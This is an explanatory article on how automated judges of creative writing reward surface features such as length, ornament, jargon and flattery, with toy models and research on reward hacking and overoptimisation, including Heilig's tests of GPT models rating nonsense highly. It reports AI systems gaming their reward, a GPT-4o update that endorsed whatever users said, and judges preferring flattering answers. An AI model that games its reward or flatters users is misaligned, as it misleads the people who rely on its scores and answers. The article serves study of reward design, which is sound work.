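# How automated judges of creative writing reward surface features, and how the result enters training data

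## Why creative writing is trained and scored by automated judges

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers build them in stages, and the later stages require a way to judge the model's output. A short program can check a sum or a piece of code, but not the quality of a short story. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as an automated judge, which takes in a story and outputs a score or a verdict. A known weakness of this method is that the score can depend partly on ornate vocabulary, metaphor or length, so a model trained to raise it may produce more of these without writing better stories.

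### From predicting text to writing on request

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers the question in two sentences and stops.

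Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses token by token, with the same prediction objective as before. This teaches the model what an answer looks like, but not which of its own attempts is better or what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies that information. The model being trained, called the policy, writes its own responses to a prompt, and each response is called a rollout. Something outside the policy gives each rollout a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable, so what the policy learns depends on where the score comes from. The cycle repeats with new prompts.

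### Stories have no answer key

A policy's final answer to a math problem can be scored against the known answer, and its code can be scored by running tests. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for stories, credits these rule-based checks, which return "correct" or "incorrect", with much of the recent progress in both fields. Writing has no standard solution to check against. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT in February 2025. One is in rhymed couplets, and the other is in looser verse with a joke about three-second memory. A reader can prefer either and give reasons, but no reference book can settle which is better, the way one could settle who was president in 2006.

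A program can still check a few things about a story, such as its length or whether it repeats itself. These checks catch broken output, but a lifeless story can pass all of them.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, call human evaluation the gold standard but say that it is expensive and slow, and that readers often disagree. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars a prompt, and the cost of a label from a strong language model at less than a cent.

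The gap matters because a training run produces so many stories. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write stories of up to 4,000 words. They ran 160 training steps with a batch size of eight, and the model wrote five stories for each prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, the model wrote 40 stories a step and 6,400 in all. The run took about 48 hours, or 18 minutes a step, so a human panel would have had to read and grade 40 stories every 18 minutes to keep up. The judge model cost about $60 for the whole run.

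The two sources differ in their errors as well as their price. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and machine-made preference data as biased but not very noisy. When ten readers disagree, their errors go in different directions, so averaging their scores removes some of the error. But if an automated judge adds half a point for every metaphor, averaging more of its scores does not remove the bias.

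### Reward models

A reward model is one of two kinds of automated judge. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a text into a single number. To train one, developers gather preference pairs: two texts for the same prompt, with a label marking the one that a human or a machine preferred. The standard way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) is the score of text A and r(B) the score of text B, then

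P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 2.0 and story B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model gives A an 82% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner, which is 0.20 if A won and 1.70 if B won. If B won, training changes the parameters much more, to raise B's score relative to A's.

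Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82 per cent, so a score of 2.0 does not mean "good" on any fixed scale. Winning a comparison does not mean a story is good either, because it may be a poor story that was paired with a worse one.

A preference pair also leaves out the reason for the preference. Li and colleagues started from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, and the annotations recorded only the final choice. If the winning stories in a set of pairs have better characters but are also longer and fuller of imagery, a reward model could fit the labels equally well by tracking character or by tracking length and imagery.

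### LLM judges

The other kind of automated judge, the LLM judge, is a general language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to evaluate text. It needs no extra layer because it writes its verdict in words. In the simplest set-up, developers prompt it with one story and ask for a score, perhaps from 1 to 10.

In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two texts in one prompt and decides which is better. Lambert reproduces a widely known prompt of this type from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge is told to compare two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then choose A, B or a tie. It is also told to ignore the answers' order and length.

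The judge may not follow such instructions. The effect of story order can be handled mechanically. Li and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the stories swapped, and looked for verdicts that didn't change with the order. There is no equivalent remedy for length and ornament, because they are part of the text wherever it appears in the prompt.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. One that Lambert prints, for a request to a museum curator, requires exactly five artefacts and also asks for "informative and engaging language". The judge can check the first criterion by counting, but the second still leaves it to decide whether the writing is good.

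Rubrics for fiction consist mostly of criteria like the second. In the rubric by Rajendhran and colleagues, a story can earn up to 100 points across six dimensions, including narrative arc, character depth and distinctive voice. It can lose up to 151 points across ten others, for faults such as generic language, predictability and overwrought prose. The judge can also add a bonus or a penalty, each of up to 8 points, and must support its scores with evidence from the story.

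Rajendhran and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this over a reward model: a single number hides which quality improved, and a reward model can become outdated as the policy's writing drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Li and colleagues share the first concern, and they fine-tuned a language model to write an analysis of both stories before picking one. They call it a generative reward model, but it belongs with the LLM judges because it is a language model that compares texts in words. Both designs make the judge's reasons easier to inspect. However, the rubric can't show whether the judge can recognise a distinctive voice or merely gives points for unusual words under that heading.

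### Four drafts of one story

Suppose a policy writes four drafts for the prompt "a lighthouse keeper's last night before the light becomes automatic", and a judge scores each one out of 10. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Draft | Judge's score | Score minus group mean | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| B | 5 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| C | 9 | +2.5 | +1.67 |
| D | 6 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

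Best-of-n is the simplest use of these scores. The system generates n drafts (here four), keeps the one with the highest score (here C) and discards the rest, without changing the model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does change the policy. It subtracts the group's mean score, 6.5, from each draft's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, 1.5, to get that draft's advantage. It then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of C become more probable and those of the other three drafts less probable, B's most of all. Most versions also limit how far the policy can move in one step or from its starting point.

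The same advantage applies to every token in a draft, so if C earned its 9 with a fine last paragraph, the three similes in its first paragraph become more probable too. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between scores, so scores of 6.4, 6.3, 6.7 and 6.4 would have produced exactly the same four advantages. When the drafts are about equally good, a judge's slight preference for one kind of sentence can therefore push the policy as hard as a large difference in quality would. Lambert discusses a variant that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ.

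### Surface features, reward hacking and slop

Here are two sentences that draft A might contain:

> Maren turned off the lamp at six and wrote the time in the log. Nobody would read it, but she checked the spelling anyway.

And here is the same moment as draft C might have it:

> Maren extinguished the lamp's trembling amber heart at six and inscribed the hour in the log, that ossuary of vanished tides. No eye would ever drink those words, yet she tended each letter as a gardener tends the graves of nameless roses.

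Both versions describe the same events, but the second has 42 words to the first's 24, several of them rare, and four figures of speech where the first has none. These are surface features, meaning properties visible without understanding the text, such as length, rare words, and density of metaphor or formatting. It takes some understanding to notice what the second version loses. Checking the spelling in a log that nobody will read is a small, odd, particular thing to do, and it tells the reader something about Maren. The second version replaces it with tending letters like roses, which could describe anyone.

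Ornate prose can be good, but a judge that rewards ornament whether or not it serves the story gives training an easy way to raise the score. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes it as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model, meaning features that merely happened to accompany the preferred texts. This requires no intent to cheat, since GRPO raises the probability of whatever scored above the group mean. If training continues after higher scores stop corresponding to better writing, the result is what researchers call overoptimisation.

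Slop is generic, low-quality text that reads as machine-made, whoever wrote it. It differs from reward hacking, which is a way of raising a score, and either can occur without the other. For example, a policy can produce slop simply because its fine-tuning examples were dull. The definition also depends on a reader's impression, so measuring slop requires more than the definition.

### Where a judge can act

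A judge's bias affects a model most directly during training, because the judge's scores are used to update the model's parameters. If the judge gives ornate prose higher scores, the model learns to write ornate prose.

Benchmarks also use automated judges. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take in a text and score its quality; developers use one to improve a model and the other to measure its performance. Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge in training. For testing, they had GPT-5.4 score stories on the training rubric and on others, but their pairwise rankings again came from a Flash judge. They also ran a blinded comparison with human readers, which is the useful safeguard here. If the automated judges in training and testing both reward ornament, a model that has learned to write ornately will score as a better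 writer on both, even if its writing has not improved.

Developers also use judges to select training data. In rejection sampling, they generate many texts per prompt, keep those with the highest scores and run supervised fine-tuning on them, which is best-of-n followed by training. Judges can select preference pairs in the same way. To get more pairs than their screenwriters could label, Li and colleagues had several strong language models compare stories and kept the pairs for which every model preferred the same story in both presentation orders. Requiring agreement filters out random error but not a bias that all the models share, and a model later trained on the selected texts can pick up that bias even if no judge scores its output.

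## How optimisation shifts from quality to surface features

How much a judge's bias affects the texts it selects depends on the weight the judge gives the surface feature and on how much the drafts vary in that feature relative to how much they vary in quality. A toy model with invented numbers makes this relationship exact, and experiments since 2022 have found much the same pattern in real language models.

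### The best of 16 drafts

In a simple model, each draft has a quality Q and an amount S of some surface feature, such as ornament, measured relative to the policy's average. Q and S are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2 respectively. The judge's score is Q + S. Readers like good stories with about the usual amount of ornament, so they value a draft at Q − 0.2 S².

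Independent variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = 2.236. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the best of 16 drafts raises the score by 1.766 × 2.236 = 3.95. This gain splits in proportion to the variances, with one fifth (0.79) going to quality and four fifths (3.16) to ornament. The same calculation for smaller numbers of drafts gives this table, in rounded figures:

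| Drafts per prompt | Judge's score | Quality | Ornament | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −1.6 |

The score keeps rising as the number of drafts increases, but readers do best with two drafts and are worse off with eight than with one. At 16 drafts, S² averages about 11.7 in the winning draft, compared with 4 in a typical draft. Readers lose about 2.35 points from this increase and gain only 0.79 from better quality.

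The gain in quality depends a good deal on how heavily the judge weights ornament. The best of 16 would gain 1.25 if the judge counted ornament at half weight and 1.77 if it ignored ornament.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same split for a score that consists of true quality plus independent noise. They treat it as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also point out that this form can't reduce quality by itself, because quality still rises with the score, only more slowly than the score does. In the table, the harm comes from the S² term, which represents the assumption that readers dislike extremes. The result also depends on the other assumptions. Selection would gain more quality if the more ornate drafts also tended to be better, and it would add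 little ornament if the policy's drafts were all about equally ornate.

### Why surface features move first

The drafts a policy writes for one prompt plausibly vary more in wording than in quality. A model asked four times for a story about the lighthouse keeper's last night may well produce four versions of much the same plot, some with six similes and some with one. GRPO compares each draft only with others written for the same prompt, so it can learn only from the differences among them.

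Surface features are also easier to change. A policy can add a simile in perhaps a dozen tokens without changing the rest of the story, whereas a better ending may depend on a detail introduced 800 tokens earlier, and the score rises only if both appear in the same rollout. Lengthening the text is easier still, because the policy only has to lower the probability of the token that ends it.

Surface features also transfer between prompts. A simile fits a story about a lighthouse, a divorce or a dragon, so the small parameter changes from rewarding similes on different prompts push in the same direction and add up. A good solution to the plot of one story does little to improve the others.

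These arguments are based on how training works, and there is less direct evidence for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* discusses an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and which OpenAI withdrew three days after release. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards in training. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises the objective that is easiest to move. The update did well on OpenAI's benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, and only some expert testers reported that it "felt off".

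### When ornament stops being a sign of skill

In human manuscripts, ornate prose may be a fair sign of quality elsewhere in the work. A writer who can control a long figurative sentence has usually read and revised a great deal, and the same practice tends to improve plots and characters. A reward model trained on preference pairs from these manuscripts would learn to reward ornament, and would score similar manuscripts more accurately as a result.

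Ornate language can be a clue to quality because skill produces both the ornament and the better story. Training on a judge's score increases the ornament directly and may not improve the skill. A language model can write "ossuary" as easily as "book", so readers can no longer infer much about the writer from the word.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which length can fail as a sign of an answer's quality. First, long answers may be better because they are more informative, but a reward model that has learned to reward length will also favour long answers that contain no more information. Second, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths in the reward model's training data but not beyond it, and optimisation pushes the policy beyond that range. They expect the second failure to account for most of the decline in their own experiments. Ornament seems open to both failures,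 although their examples concern only length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes surface features as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so removing them from a judge can make it worse at judging ordinary text.

### The gold-judge experiment of 2022

Tracking how quality rises and falls during optimisation requires measuring true quality at every stage, and that many human labels were too expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main runs, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy alone, by best-of-n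 or reinforcement learning, and used the gold judge only to score the results.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P₀(x) is the probability that the starting policy writes text x, and P(x) is the probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / P₀(x)), summed over all texts x.

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favours texts that the old one rarely wrote. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training raises a policy's share of ornate drafts from one in five to four in five and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.8 log 4 + 0.2 log ¼ = 0.83 nats. For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the divergence without sampling. For 16 drafts, it is 1.84 nats.

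Gao and colleagues set d = √KL and looked for curves that would predict the gold score. Two simple ones fitted well, with constants a and b that depend on the proxy:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(a − b d);
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b log d).

In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 drafts. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and bends down more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

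Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and fell more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL can't be used to compare the two methods. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

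A held-out test set offers little protection against overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy gets high proxy scores on new prompts too, but the proxy no longer matches what people want.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithmic term shouldn't be treated as established.

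Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. They advise letting the KL budget grow with log M and no faster, because a larger budget risks overoptimising against the proxy. The √(log M) fit was close in all their settings, although log M fit about as well for the smallest proxies.

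Aouad and colleagues also conclude that optimising a reward resembles picking from normally distributed draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the toy model above. They prove that a budget of K nats can raise quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of 16 drafts, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. In the toy model, a perfect judge reaches 1.77 and the judge that counts ornament in full reaches 0.79.

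Both experiments use a reward model, the gold judge, as the ground truth, so neither measures how far that judge differs from human readers. Neither experiment was about fiction. The closest test for fiction is a 2026 run that trained a story model for 200 steps on a human-preference reward model. Researchers have also repeated the gold-judge design with judges that reason before they score.

### Length, the first well-studied case

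The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. Researchers had noticed by 2020 that models wrote longer answers after training on human preferences, but they mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect more thoroughly by training 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

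To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, they sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. Only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53 per cent on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred this policy's WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the dialogues, the length-only policy was slightly ahead, with 64 per cent against 63.

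Length-only training evidently changed something besides the length of the answers, because a preference for long answers can't fully explain the simulated annotators' choices. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer WebGPT answers than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48 per cent of comparisons.

The reward models greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56 per cent of the WebGPT pairs, yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned during training. It never became confident either way on most pairs. Those on which it did were largely pairs where length predicted the preferred answer, and its confident mistakes also favoured the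 longer answer.

Balancing the WebGPT data so that long and short answers won equally often removed the correlation, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. The same step worked much better on the Stack Exchange data, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and the annotators preferred them to answers from standard training 57 per cent of the time.

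Benchmarks had the same problem. Lambert recalls that in April 2024 a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test scored by an LLM judge, but the result did not hold up in use. AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, added corrections for length. He also notes that people who vote on chatbot answers tend to prefer longer ones, so the preference did not originate with LLM judges.

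Training still inflates answer length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a rescaled reward, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was unnecessary. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30 per cent longer than those trained partly on rule-based rewards.

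Not every judge favours verbose answers, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics. An older model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 84 per cent of the time when the correct solution was verbose, and about half the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise.

Penalising length does not solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a penalty on every token. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and get fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its results on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

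The toy model shows part of the reason. If a confident tone is added as a second surface feature, independent of the others and with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the judge counts it in full, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts gains 1.48 in confidence. If the judge then stops counting ornament, that gain rises to 2.20, because confidence now accounts for more of the difference between scores. The gain in quality also rises, from 0.66 to 0.98, so in this model the repair is worth making even though it worsens the second bias. The toy model doesn't predict the further harm that Lamparth and colleagues measured, a loss of accuracy. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift of this kind.

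### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main lever against overoptimisation in practice. Developers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so the policy maximises

average score − β × KL,

where KL measures the distance from the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each text by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

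In the toy model, this raises average quality by 1/β and average ornament by 4/β. With β = 2 the gains are 0.5 and 2, and with β = 1 they are 1 and 4. A stronger penalty shrinks both gains but keeps their ratio at one to four. Readers do best at β = 6.4, where the average value of a draft to them is −0.72, slightly better than the initial −0.8. At β = 1 the average is −3.0.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with a penalty as without one, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

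The KL penalty does prevent text that the starting policy would almost never write. A page of one repeated word is very improbable under that policy, so moving towards it greatly increases the KL divergence. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is why their length-only reward worked better with the penalty than without it. The penalty does less to prevent ornament, because the starting policy already writes ornate drafts. Raising their share from one in five to four in five adds 0.83 nats of KL divergence, about as much as keeping the best of five drafts.

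In one set of experiments, tripling the penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, still above the starting average of 100. But the reward also fell, and annotators preferred the answers from standard training. The stronger penalty didn't shorten answers in the dialogues.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is a theoretical study of when a KL penalty guarantees good results from a faulty reward. If the errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score without limit by putting a tiny probability on texts with extremely high scores, with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality.

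They tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they think real errors are probably not independent of quality. The errors in the toy model are not independent either, since S enters both the judge's error and the readers' dislike.

### Image generators

Image models trained on aesthetic scores can drift in the same way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on aesthetic, preference and prompt-matching rewards produced high-scoring images full of visual artefacts, and that combining several rewards only partly helped. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), optimising images for an aesthetic score raised that score while two preference scores left out of the optimisation fell steadily. The drift is avoidable, at least over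 short runs. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive KL penalty kept rewards high while reducing the blank white backgrounds that had accompanied reward hacking. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) changed only the random noise from which each image starts. After 800 steps of optimising for an aesthetic score, the images were almost as varied as before and did better on two separate measures of image quality. Those measures are also automated, so they don't show what human viewers would have thought.

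## GPT models that rate nonsense as good literature

In tests reported in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT models gave high marks for literary quality to sentences that mean almost nothing. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, ran the tests after criticising GPT-5's fiction. He also suspects that AI judges that rate such sentences highly shaped GPT-5's prose, but that is much harder to establish than the test results.

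### An overloaded style

Language models wrote in this style before GPT-5. On 11 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a 1,200-word story by a new model that he said was good at creative writing. He had asked it for a metafictional story (one that draws attention to being fiction) about AI and grief. A close reading in the magazine The Drift quotes the story's opening, which describes the constraints of the prompt as "humming like a server farm at midnight". The comparison makes sense, since constraints might run in the background like machinery, but "midnight" only adds atmosphere, because a server farm hums the same way at any hour.

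Another sentence in the story is more crowded with images. It compares the prompt to a spell and the rest of the story to scaffolding, then describes characters cut from whole cloth and "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". The imagery moves from magic to building work to dressmaking in about thirty words. Each image has a possible meaning, and "whole cloth" is a fair pun on making things up, but none builds on the one before, and together they don't form a coherent picture.

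The blogger nostalgebraist analysed this style in a 2025 essay, *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, about the fiction of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The title, a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", puts two unrelated words side by side and leaves the reader to connect them. According to the summary of the essay in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Alexander, 2026), R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", a term also taken from Ginsberg, meaning flashy stylistic moves that impress the reader at once.

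An eyeball kick takes effect within a phrase, so a judge can notice it without following the story. Good writers use them too, and Ginsberg's phrase has lasted for seventy years. The machine-written examples contain too many eyeball kicks that have little to do with one another. In the most extreme versions of this style, nothing connects them, and the text is nonsense written in literary vocabulary.

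### Heilig's tests

Heilig criticised GPT-5 in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. He argued that its fiction sounded literary but often made no sense, and that OpenAI had optimised the model to write text that other language models would rate highly, at the expense of coherence for human readers. He also described a first experiment with GPT as the judge.

A larger experiment followed in 2026. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the design. Heilig started with three deliberately plain sentences:

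> The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera.

From these he wrote variants that moved further and further from ordinary sense, using words from categories such as the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated each variant out of 10 for literary quality. Heilig repeated the tests many times, which matters because a language model can give the same text different marks on different runs. One of the most extreme variants began:

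> Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum.

The nonsense text ends with photons whispering prayers, and it doesn't mention the man, the street or the camera from the plain text. Götterdämmerung is the twilight of the gods, an eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Nothing can bleed through a hash, and nothing can pool in a void, because a void has no floor. The GPT models still rated the text highly. Length can't explain much of this, because the plain text has 14 words and the nonsense has 17.

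The models still rated nonsense highly when Heilig switched on their reasoning, the mode in which a model generates a long passage of working before its answer. This working might expose the lack of meaning, but it can also produce an interpretation, and almost any pairing of words will support one if the judge starts by assuming that the text is literature.

Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time. After his first publication, he also noticed that GPT had started calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. The model may instead have picked up the phrases from ordinary training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which describes the model and its safety tests, lists publicly available internet text among the training data, and Heilig's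 phrases were online by then. Under either explanation, phrases that the model can already recognise as nonsense are no longer a fair test, so later experiments need new ones.

In another test, which didn't involve fiction, Heilig added nonsense to an argument and asked the model to evaluate it. The model sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower. A lower rating is defensible because irrelevant padding makes an argument worse, but a higher one is an error, since nonsense gives no reason to believe the conclusion. Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that this could leave processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation". He gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

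Heilig's 2026 work had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and it covered only one developer's models. AFP's report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unknown, as is whether ratings rose steadily as the text made less sense. The texts were also very short. A three-sentence passage has hardly any plot or character, so the judge has little to rate except the wording. The same bias might matter less in a 4,000-word story, where the judge has more to rate.

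The most extreme variants are also both ornate and meaningless, so a high mark could mean either that the judge rewards ornament enough to outweigh the nonsense or that it doesn't detect the nonsense at all. Testing plain nonsense, such as "The street walked down the man. It was seeing.", would help to separate these explanations. If judges gave it a low mark, they could evidently detect nonsense in simple words, and the ornament would be hiding it in the extreme variants.

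### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a more controlled design to test five features of answers to questions: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For jargon, one answer might say that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the other says that it facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis".

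To make a pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Because the model had rewritten both versions, any side effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, should be present in both and largely cancel out.

The researchers gave the pairs to four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People also compared 100 pairs for each feature, with three people judging each pair and the majority deciding. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 per cent of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time.

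The LLM judges, which are more similar to the GPT models that Heilig tested, showed a different pattern. They departed furthest from human preferences on length and vagueness, rather than jargon. They also chose the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The reward models' preference for jargon may come partly from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the collection used to train all four models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was labelled the better one 54.4 per cent of the time. This slight bias is close to the 56 per cent preference for longer answers that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT, and the reward models seem to have amplified it in a similar way. In the controlled pairs, the average correlation between a feature and being preferred was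 +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

People's preference for jargon was also weaker in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the only thing that changes. It is also plausible that jargon, like length and ornament, often accompanies quality in ordinary answers but not when someone adds it on its own.

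The researchers partly corrected this by taking preference pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, rewriting the losing answer to include it, and training the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. Disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favored more than people did, because the extra training made the models favor them too little. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

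The experiment used short factual answers, in which jargon obscures information. In fiction, an unusual word may be the point of the sentence, so the results don't show how often a judge is wrong to reward unusual words in stories.

### What judges praise and what lowers their scores

The most direct evidence on literary prose points partly the other way. Moëll's *What is Good?* (2026) first had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts from six levels, ranging from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to anonymous forum posts. Over five runs, R1 put about 79 per cent of the texts on the right level. By a standard readability formula, the news reports were the hardest texts in the set and the literary ones were much easier. R1 still gave the news around 6 out of 10 and the literature mostly 9 or 10, so it wasn't simply rewarding difficult language.

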